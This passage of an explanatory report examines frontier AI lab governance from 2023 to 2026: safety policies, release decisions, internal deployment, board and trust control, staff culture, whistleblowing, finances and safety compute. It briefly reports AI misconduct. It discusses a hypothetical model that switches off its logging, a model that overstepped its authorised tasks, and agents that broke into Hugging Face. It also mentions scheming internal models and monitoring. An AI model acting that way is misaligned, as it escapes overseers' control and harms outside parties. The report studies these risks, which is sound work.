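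These promises allowed for exceptions if competitors were less careful. Anthropic had warned from the start that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk. When several labs have such clauses, one careless lab can give all the others grounds to drop or relax their commitments.

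In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the general pledge to pause. It gave three reasons: uncertain test results made a weak public case for action, governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. For example, RAND, an American research organisation, had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic argued that if a careful lab paused alone, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

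The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans, which don't depend on what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. It commits Anthropic to delay a model only if the model has crossed the threshold for automated research, and only in some situations.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer has a significant lead |
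| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| Competitors are close and at least one is careless | None |

The third situation is not in the policy, but it covers the cases the other two leave out. It also looks most like late 2026, when several companies are close to the lead and scorecards show wide differences in their safety practices.

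If the model that switched off the logging had crossed the threshold, and a careless rival were close behind, Anthropic could release it without breaking any commitment to delay. Anthropic would still have to publish its reasons and compare its safeguards with those of its competitors. If its case relied heavily on the danger already posed by other companies' models, the board and the trust would have to approve it. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing even where the policy does not require it.

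The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that published risk reports can substitute for a firm commitment. A company could deliberately write a report that looked thorough but revealed little, and it is unclear who would decide whether a report was good enough. thezvi considers it a warning sign that Anthropic has written one framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps its own policy separately. One innocent explanation is that the law covers smaller disasters than the policy does. It is harder to say who judges the reports, since Anthropic requires an outside review only when a report covers a model past the research threshold and leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for one.

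Amodei (2026) still makes a broader promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find this out. OpenAI has likewise said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. Neither statement includes a test for when to stop.

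Anthropic argues that the old policy worked best by forcing it to get safety work done on time, and that public goals can do the same. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways around its own chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do so. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic built an automated system, compared the system's findings with those of the outsiders, and declared the goal met in October, almost three months early. This work is useful, but Anthropic chose the goal and graded the result, and missing the goal would not have obliged it to hold back a model.

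### Three release decisions in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company decided against a general release and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software before attackers had similar tools. It later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries.

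Anthropic's policy did not require this restriction, because none of its four thresholds covers customers who use a model for hacking. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by misaligned AI, and one concerns automated research.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does cover hacking. The 2025 version required safeguards before release for a model at the "High" level of capability, and during development too for one at the "Critical" level. OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for the Critical level, and the framework required it to halt further development of any model that reached that level until it had.

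In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical. The company paused some of its training. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, it was also rewriting the framework and had introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%, a measurable alignment tax. On 1 September, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model, and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full abilities.

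OpenAI slowed down, as its policy required. But it was still working out the safeguards for a Critical model when it already had one to sell. Writing conditions in advance is supposed to avoid this kind of commercial pressure.

In internal tests, the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not reliably stay within the tasks OpenAI had authorised. In late September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

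The 2025 framework's thresholds would not have required this, because they concerned biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model can overstep its instructions without reaching any of those thresholds. OpenAI had strengthened its alignment requirements after July and now asks for more evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended.

This is the real decision closest to the invented case of the logging model, and OpenAI waited. Waiting probably cost it less than in the invented case, because it had GPT-6.2 Astra ready to sell in November.

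The labs were more careful with Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra than their written thresholds required. This suggests that executives will sometimes give up sales for safety, at least for a while. It also means that other executives could have released both models under the same policies.

### Use inside the lab

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It was the best-known AI accident of the year, and rules about public release would not have prevented it.

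Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They argue that this can be riskier than a public release because the internal version may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions, and staff may use it for the most sensitive work, including designing the next model. If the internal model were scheming, it could influence its successors before anyone outside the company knew it existed.

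Competition makes the problem worse. A model that speeds up research may be worth more to a lab as a way to get further ahead than as a product. Stix and colleagues therefore expect labs to keep some of their best systems to themselves, perhaps permanently. A policy that required tests only at release would not cover those systems while they were kept internal.

Laws could in principle cover AI models used only inside a company. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European legal texts, passed and proposed, and found that in most of them a court could read "deploy" to cover more than public or commercial release. Rules for other dangerous products, such as new pesticides and biological agents, already cover research and internal handling. For AI, Stix and colleagues recommend testing a model for scheming before staff start using it, limiting who can use it and for what,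 and having a dedicated board oversee these decisions.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since extended their rules to internal use. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, it relies heavily on isolation and keeps models off the live internet. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese technology news report from IT之家, a model may have access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its code once employees start using it. OpenAI then depends more on the model's alignment and on monitoring, which now covers every internal deployment where a model can use tools. The company's safety advisers and a committee of its non-profit's board "may" look at these decisions, so their involvement appears to be optional.

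In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to document a training run's safety before continuing it. Ideally, they would do so with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and concedes that it will be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

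Anthropic relies more on disclosure. It publishes risk reports every three to six months, and these must cover an internal model if it could pose much greater risks of sabotage or runaway research than earlier models. This includes any model that does large-scale research without supervision. If Anthropic finds between reports that it is already using such a model, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, so outsiders may not learn of the risks until the model has been in use for weeks.

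On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before letting a newly trained model do research on future models, and it has paused the general release of new frontier models in the meantime, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Two weeks is long enough for many automated tests, but much too short for a laboratory trial or the three months of repairs in the invented case.

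Anthropic also plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, because rules against releasing dangerous models may not be enough (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). Amodei wants the law to go further and require every company to assess a model's risks before training it and again before using it internally (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026).

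## Company control and staff culture, 2023 to 2026

A frontier safety policy leaves the final decision to a few executives. The company's legal structure determines who can overrule or replace them, and the executives depend on their staff to warn them in time.

### What directors may do when safety costs money

In an ordinary corporation, stockholders elect the directors, who choose the chief executive. Stockholders can also remove or sue directors. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's account of its structure, points out that these powers push directors towards the stockholders' financial interests.

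Courts do give directors wide discretion. If the lab whose model switched off the logging were an ordinary corporation, its board could probably defend the three months of repairs as protecting the company's reputation. But stockholders who wanted the $2 billion could vote the directors out. Meta is an ordinary corporation, but Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes, so it can be about as careful as he wants.

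Directors have less discretion when someone offers to buy the company. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Gadinis says Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that refusing it would have breached their duty to stockholders, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. By the same logic, the directors of a careful lab might have to sell it to a careless company that offered enough money.

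A public benefit corporation (PBC) states a public purpose in its charter, and Delaware law lets its directors balance that purpose against profit. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both PBCs. PBC directors could openly count the $5 billion of expected damage that the repairs would prevent, but the law doesn't require them to choose the repairs, and only stockholders can elect or sue them. A company can also give up PBC status, as xAI did by May 2024.

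A lab can let someone other than investors choose its directors. OpenAI gave this power to a nonprofit, and Anthropic gave part of it to a trust.

### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control. The board's duty was to the mission of making sure AGI benefits all of humanity.

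On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no example. They had the legal right to dismiss him. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no seat on the board and heard the news only shortly before the public did.

Over the weekend, investors pressed the board to reverse its decision, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many liked Altman, but they also had money at stake, because a planned sale of staff shares valued the company at about $86 billion. According to press reports, the directors also asked Anthropic about a merger, and Dario Amodei declined. By the following Wednesday Altman was back in charge,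 and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him kept a seat.

The board had formal control of the company, but much of the company's value lay in its staff, who could leave together for its partner Microsoft, which already had the computers and rights to the technology. If they had left, the same work would have continued there without a nonprofit overseeing it. By then, even directors who cared only about the mission may have done better to give in.

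The episode's implications for safety are less clear. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board and concluded in March 2024 that it came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Both accounts could be true, because a board that cannot rely on what it is told cannot oversee safety, even if it has no objection to any particular product. Nobody knows whether 700 people would have signed the letter if the board had instead announced that it was stopping a dangerous model.

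Staff can also push a company towards restraint. In 2018, Google withdrew from Project Maven, which used AI to classify drone video for the US military, after employee protests and press coverage.

### From the profit cap to the recapitalisation

Under the 2019 structure, OpenAI's first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

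Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's effort to restructure to Altman's dismissal and return. OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, and in 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation. OpenAI completed the recapitalisation that October, removing the cap on investors' profits. The nonprofit received about 26% of the shares and the right to more if the share price rose enough.

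Under OpenAI's old structure, the nonprofit would have received all remaining profits once investors had reached their caps. Now it gets about 26 cents of every dollar from the start. This change probably leaves it better off if OpenAI does fairly well, and much worse off if OpenAI makes the enormous profits that the cap was meant for.

The attorneys general attached conditions, which appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). These matter most for safety:

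- The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors, through a special class of stock, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, and may not consider stockholders' money.
- The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board, can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the PBC's board, but can attend its meetings and receives the same information.
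- California gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to give up control or change the PBC's mission, and can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the plan.

The second condition goes well beyond what PBC law requires. In the hypothetical case, the directors would have to ignore the $2 billion. Competition could still influence a board that thinks only about the mission, because the directors could argue that a three-month delay would let a less careful rival take the lead, and that this would be bad for humanity.

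The committee can act on risks that OpenAI's written policy leaves out. It could have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, because the model overstepped its instructions, which the 2025 thresholds did not cover. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise opposition to the restructuring, counted the mission-only duty and the committee's power as "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

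The conditions also affect OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which contains its promise to stop and assist. California requires the PBC to publish the Charter as a description of the principles it will use, so the company presumably cannot delete it. California can now take a dispute to court, but the agreement does not specify when the promise would apply.

The weak point is the nonprofit's independence. Only two of its directors have to stay off the PBC's board, so most can sit on both boards and supervise themselves. The nonprofit's board can also give up its special stock. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Altman's dismissal was arguably an attempt to do so, but its failure supports Weissman's point.

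### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and designed a different arrangement, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its five trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and the trustees elect their successors. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect some of the company's directors.

The trust's power grew slowly. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reports that it elected one of five directors in late 2023. Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. The documents for Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 show how much of that majority the trust controls. Ortutay describes seven seats.

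| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| 3 | The trust alone |
| 3 | Other stockholders, with the seven founders holding 50.1% of the vote |
| 1 | The trust nominates, but the board's nominating committee must consent to any appointment or removal |

Ortutay reports that the founders are likely to control the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires companies to fill that committee with independent directors. But The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) explains that Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company", because the trust elects most of the board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The exemption therefore helps the founders keep a veto over the board seat that gives the trust its nominal majority.

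Anthropic's trust does not run the company and cannot dismiss the chief executive. The share structure described in NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* gives it power only over directors. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, writes that the trust can technically stop a model's release. Its right to approve certain releases comes from Anthropic's own safety policy, which the company can revise.

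The seven founders can also abolish the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders consents, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School imagines a dispute over whether to hold back an advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests. In that case, he thinks the founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise the trustees' power.

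Employees would have a financial reason to join such an alliance. NPR estimates their combined stake at $232 billion, so a delay that took 5% off the share price would cost them $11.6 billion. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their personal motive, although a higher share price would also give them more to donate.

The trust has used its power to appoint directors. As far as is publicly known, it has not removed one or openly opposed management, even when Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause in February 2026. The trustees may have agreed with that decision, or argued against it privately and lost. Anthropic says it expects the trust to deal with extreme events and long-range issues, not daily business, so a few years without visible intervention are little evidence of whether the trust is strong or weak.

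Gillian Hadfield, who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that stability was one of the aims. She thought a crisis like OpenAI's could still happen at Anthropic. If it did, the trustees would start with less formal power than OpenAI's board had in 2023 and face founders with half the votes.

### What a careful organisation does

Legal control is of little use unless people notice the danger and are prepared to stop work. *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* (Arnold, 2023) examines a plan that several labs shared in some form. Under this plan, a lab uses weak AI to help align stronger AI, makes its systems more powerful in careful steps, and pauses when the next step looks too dangerous. Arnold, who helps run the discussion site LessWrong, argues that the pause could easily fail because of ordinary management problems.

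Careful work is slow and annoying, so employees who don't believe in the danger will look for ways around the rules. The warning signs are subtle, and people are bad at noticing facts that would upset their plans. A pause also leaves hundreds of people with nothing to do, so managers have to invent work for them just when managers most need time to think. Staff who fear for their jobs will press for a restart, and researchers who disagree can take what they know to a less careful company. Arnold therefore wants labs to explain to staff well in advance when they would pause and what everyone would do during the pause.

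He recommends learning from high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous, complicated work with very few accidents. The usual examples are nuclear power plants, air traffic control and aircraft carriers, where many of the crew are teenagers with a few months' training. A comment under Arnold's post summarises five principles from *Managing the Unexpected*, a management book about these organisations. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the invented case.

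| Principle | After the model switches off the logging |
|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Treat it as a near miss and search for others, even though nothing broke |
| Reluctance to simplify | Don't call it a bug until people from several teams have examined it |
| Sensitivity to operations | Have managers look at what the model did, as well as its test scores |
| Commitment to resilience | Have people and computers free for an investigation that nobody planned |
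| Deference to expertise | Let the engineer who knows the model best stop the work, whoever outranks her |

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia illustrates the second principle. NASA classified damage to the shuttle as a maintenance problem with its tiles, which made the damage seem less important. The shuttle broke up on its return in 2003, and all seven astronauts died.

Arnold thinks building such a culture takes years and has to be among a lab's top three priorities. A group of five Iowa hospitals reported a large fall in serious safety events, but only after about eight years of effort, and Arnold isn't sure he believes the figures. Hospitals also have an advantage over AI labs, because their staff can see when a patient dies.

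Biological laboratories may be a closer but less encouraging comparison. A commenter described a high-security laboratory that worked with Covid, where staff had about a month of safety training and had to pass an exam. They still put off changing the filters in their protective suits and stayed all night without proper sleep to finish experiments. The commenter thought they did this because nothing bad had happened before. Arnold adds that some biosafety rules are so strict that workers stop taking them seriously, so a lab that only adds rules could make the problem worse.

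This evidence is thin. Arnold says his earlier notes, *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, came from a few hours' reading, and he admits he cannot prove the claim about the top three priorities. The high-reliability organisations also repeat much the same operations every day, while a frontier lab builds a new kind of system every few months. Still, his list of obstacles, written eight months before the events at OpenAI in November 2023, describes them fairly well.

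### Hiring and internal audit

Arnold advised new labs to stay small until they had a good culture and a plan for preserving it as they grew. Anthropic had about 300 employees in late 2023 and 5,300 three years later. At that rate of growth, most employees at any time are recent hires.

Hiring people who already take the risks seriously should make it easier for a lab to pause, but the lab may end up with staff who all believe that humanity needs their company to win. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, told Ortutay that people in Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" might not even ask the right questions about public benefit. Anthropic assures investors in its listing documents that it has a "low-ego, truth-seeking environment" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*), but investors can't easily check this.

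An internal audit team is one way for a board to check what executives tell it. *Ideas for AI labs* includes a 2023 proposal by Jonas Schuett that labs set up a team to assess how the company manages risk, independent of senior management and reporting directly to the board. OpenAI's directors learned about ChatGPT on Twitter, and such a team could have told them earlier. Staff could also take concerns to it. The team would slow some work down, and its usefulness would depend on the people in it. The internal teams promised under the White House accord would not provide the same independent check if they reported to the chief executive.

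### Freedom to speak

In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly, refused to sign. He said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

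Altman said he was embarrassed, that he had not known of the terms, and that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back. The company dropped the terms and released former staff from their promises. That July, an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that some of Anthropic's severance agreements had contained similar language, and said the company would not enforce it.

The secrecy made the terms especially harmful. Outsiders had taken the silence of former staff as mild evidence that nothing was badly wrong, without knowing that some of them would risk losing a fortune by talking.

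In June 2024, 13 current and former employees, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers that worried them were perfectly legal. They asked companies to do four things:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks
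- create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- let staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not punish people who go public with confidential information after other channels have failed

That October, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, and other labs have since published theirs. The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because it lets the employee decide when the other channels have failed.

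Part of this has been law in California since January 2026, under SB 53. The law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents if they tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with power to investigate about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported a concern and quarterly updates to the company's directors.

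Suppose an engineer on the safety team learns that her managers plan to release the model that switched off the logging and have left its behaviour out of the risk report. SB 53 would probably protect her if she told the attorney general, but it would not protect her if she told a newspaper. A colleague in sales who learned of the plan might not be protected in either case.

### Staff testimony in 2026

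Several people have criticised their employers this year. In February, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned and published a farewell letter saying he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, including inside the company. The same week, Zoë Hitzig wrote in the *New York Times* that she had left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Tangermann reports that, before Anthropic's listing, a former employee told The Verge that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had no "meaningful power". Some staff have spoken up without leaving, for example in a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

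Employees who speak out know things that outsiders cannot find out, but they are not a random sample of staff. Contented employees rarely write open letters, and former employees may have quarrelled with a manager or joined a competitor. Current employees hold shares that could lose value if they complain. The 700 signatures of November 2023 are also hard to interpret, because staff were under pressure to sign.

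A witness's account is harder to dismiss when it makes claims that someone else can check than when it gives only a general impression. Sharma's letter describes pressures at Anthropic but identifies no decision that the company got wrong, so readers who trust the company can dismiss it. By contrast, Vox obtained the documents containing OpenAI's non-disparagement terms, and OpenAI changed its practice within days.

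Outsiders cannot observe a lab's culture directly, but labs could publish the results of anonymous staff surveys, which would be better evidence than letters from former employees. Many American hospitals give all their staff a standard survey of this kind, which asks, for example, whether they feel free to question the decisions of people with more authority. No frontier lab is known to publish results from such a survey.

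## Money, computing power and safety research, 2023 to 2026

Most of the measures described so far cost money, and many would achieve little at a company whose models nobody uses. Some people therefore argue that a careful lab should gather as much money, computing power and talent as it can. Critics reply that this speeds up the race between labs and makes that lab less careful.

### Reasons to stay at the frontier

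Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that the best safety research needs frontier models. Some dangers may appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to check whether a method that works today still works on bigger models. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only people working with them will be able to prove it.

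A separate premise is that a leading lab sets norms. Karnofsky hopes rivals will copy such a lab's cheap safety measures. He also told 80,000 Hours that a reputation for responsibility helps a lab recruit, which pressures its competitors to improve.

People also argue that commercial success gives a lab influence. A rich lab can buy chips, hire the researchers it wants and spend money on politics, and governments have more reason to listen to a company whose models they use.

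Each of these premises could be false even if the others are true. If only the claim about research is true, a lab needs a large model but no customers. Anthropic was close to this position in spring 2022, when it trained the first version of Claude and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began selling Claude after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. But each new frontier model tends to cost more than the last, so a lab without very large donations ends up selling products.

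In his 2023 advice to labs, Karnofsky described balancing success and caution as walking a tightrope. He wrote less about success because he expected companies to pursue it without his encouragement.

### The case against

Even a careful new lab adds a competitor, and in the 2013 race model, more teams generally mean more risk. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that safety research on large models could accelerate dangerous technology, and called the trade-off a "balancing act". By November 2026 its model led an independent ranking, so the company was helping to set the pace of AI development.

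Karnofsky replies, as he did to the idea of Anthropic dropping out, that less careful companies would carry on. He thinks they would do so even if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies. But he partly concedes the critics' point, since he says that some people now work on capabilities because they care about safety.

Investors can also gain power over a lab. In his web note *Anthropic*, Matuschak complained that the 2023 essay did not discuss anyone's incentives. He thought the founders, funders and employees would all have enormous reasons to accelerate, and that any claim they would resist needed a much longer defence.

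Even safety research can draw money and talent into making models more capable. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. This makes models better behaved and also easier to sell. Anthropic counts the method as safety research, but acknowledges that people in the field often debate whether it is.

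### What the accounts show

Labs often report "annualised" revenue, usually a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. These figures are unaudited, and at a fast-growing company they are much higher than its actual revenue over the past year.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, used such figures to compare revenue growth after each company passed $1 billion. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold. Anthropic could have overtaken OpenAI by mid-2026 on those trends, although its growth had already slowed to sevenfold a year. OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing until 2027, so outsiders have no comparable prospectus to check its figures against.

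Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus gives more reliable figures, although half-year accounts in a prospectus are usually unaudited too. The figures below come from the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
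| Operating loss | $2.1 billion | $0.69 billion |
| Net loss | $13 billion | $80.7 billion |

The $80.7 billion loss is mostly an accounting effect. It also appears in the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Investors had lent Anthropic money under terms that let them convert the loans into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the right to convert, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. This and similar items account for $72.4 billion of the total. In the second quarter, Anthropic made its first operating profit, on revenue of $11.6 billion, or about $46 billion annualised.

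Much of the money goes on computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, but OpenAI started from a stronger position. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's capacity at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Anthropic had significantly less at the end of 2025, though probably more than a million.

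Staying at the frontier has therefore brought Anthropic more resources than most safety researchers could have expected in 2023, but also obligations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. That is about 17 times its annualised revenue in the second quarter, so Anthropic has to keep growing to pay for it. Amazon and Google own part of the company. They and Microsoft also sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it.

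These obligations would matter most in what Anthropic's 2023 essay called the pessimistic scenario, in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe. Anthropic's role would then be to raise the alarm and help prevent anyone from building it. A company that did this now would be telling its shareholders and suppliers that its main plan for growth was too dangerous to carry out.

Karnofsky had advised labs to prepare investors for decisions of this kind, and the prospectus is what investors read before they bought shares. Mowshowitz thinks it plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it "closes the loop" by having its AI systems help build better ones. Companies write prospectuses to sell shares and avoid lawsuits, so this one is weak evidence of what Anthropic's executives would do in an emergency.

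### Norms and the movement of staff

Frontier safety policies spread quickly after Anthropic published the first one, which supports the idea that leading labs set norms. Military work is a counterexample, because the careful companies' restrictions did not become the industry's norm. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, then gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. They sought defence partnerships, joining xAI and Mistral, which both received failing grades in the institute's index. Government demand may explain the reversals better than imitation does.

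Staff sometimes leave for a lab they consider more responsible. In May 2024, Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he co-led research on controlling very advanced AI, and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Jan Hendrik Kirchner and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman were among the researchers who had left by August, according to Fortune (2024). Leike and Kirchner now publish safety research at Anthropic.

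These individual cases do not show the overall flow of staff between labs, but they do show a drawback of gathering careful people in one place. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and Leike's co-leader, left the company in the same week. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites sources who said Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough standing to win it more computing power.

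### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI set up Leike and Sutskever's team, Superalignment, in July 2023 and promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning AI much smarter than people (OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023)).

Ten months later, OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. Half a dozen sources told Kahn that the team never got close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and managers routinely refused Superalignment's requests for extra chips in between. Five of the sources said the problem got worse after the attempt to dismiss Altman, while another said it had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* reported in 2026 that the team had received only 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

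The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The base for the 20% was fixed in July 2023, but Epoch AI found from OpenAI's disclosures that the company's computing capacity has roughly tripled every year. At that rate, even if the team could always use a fifth of the 2023 capacity, the most generous reading of the promise, its share of the total would have fallen to about 7% after one year, 2% after two and 0.7% after three. The shares would be higher if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

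OpenAI moved the team's researchers into its wider research division. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes thought critics had good reason to be sceptical but, as his title suggests, that the move might have benefits. Researchers who work alongside the people building a model may have more influence on it. But once a safety team has no separate budget, it is harder to check whether the company has kept a promise about its size.

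No frontier lab is known to publish the share of its computing power that goes to safety research. Epoch AI divides AI companies' spending into computing for research, other computing, staff and everything else. For Anthropic, it cannot separate out staff costs.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) uses a language model to classify the titles of labs' publications, but publications are a poor guide to spending. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally does not publish its capabilities research, so safety would make up a larger share of its publications than of its work. A useful disclosure would give the computing power that safety teams used last quarter, the total the company used, and the rule for deciding what counts as safety.

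### Automated alignment researchers

The Superalignment team wanted to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it at a huge scale. Leike and Kirchner have pursued the same idea at Anthropic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that AI agents did better than human researchers at training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one.

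In Anthropic's August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten known problems, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). The agents worked on one problem at a time.

1. Four AI "librarians" survey the existing research.
2. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 each propose a training method and write a short paper about it before seeing any results.
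3. Another copy of Opus 4.8 reads the code. It rejects methods that use test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. Each agent trains a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scores the trained model. The agents read each other's results and try again, for up to 48 hours.

The score is the share of the gap to perfection that a method closes:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

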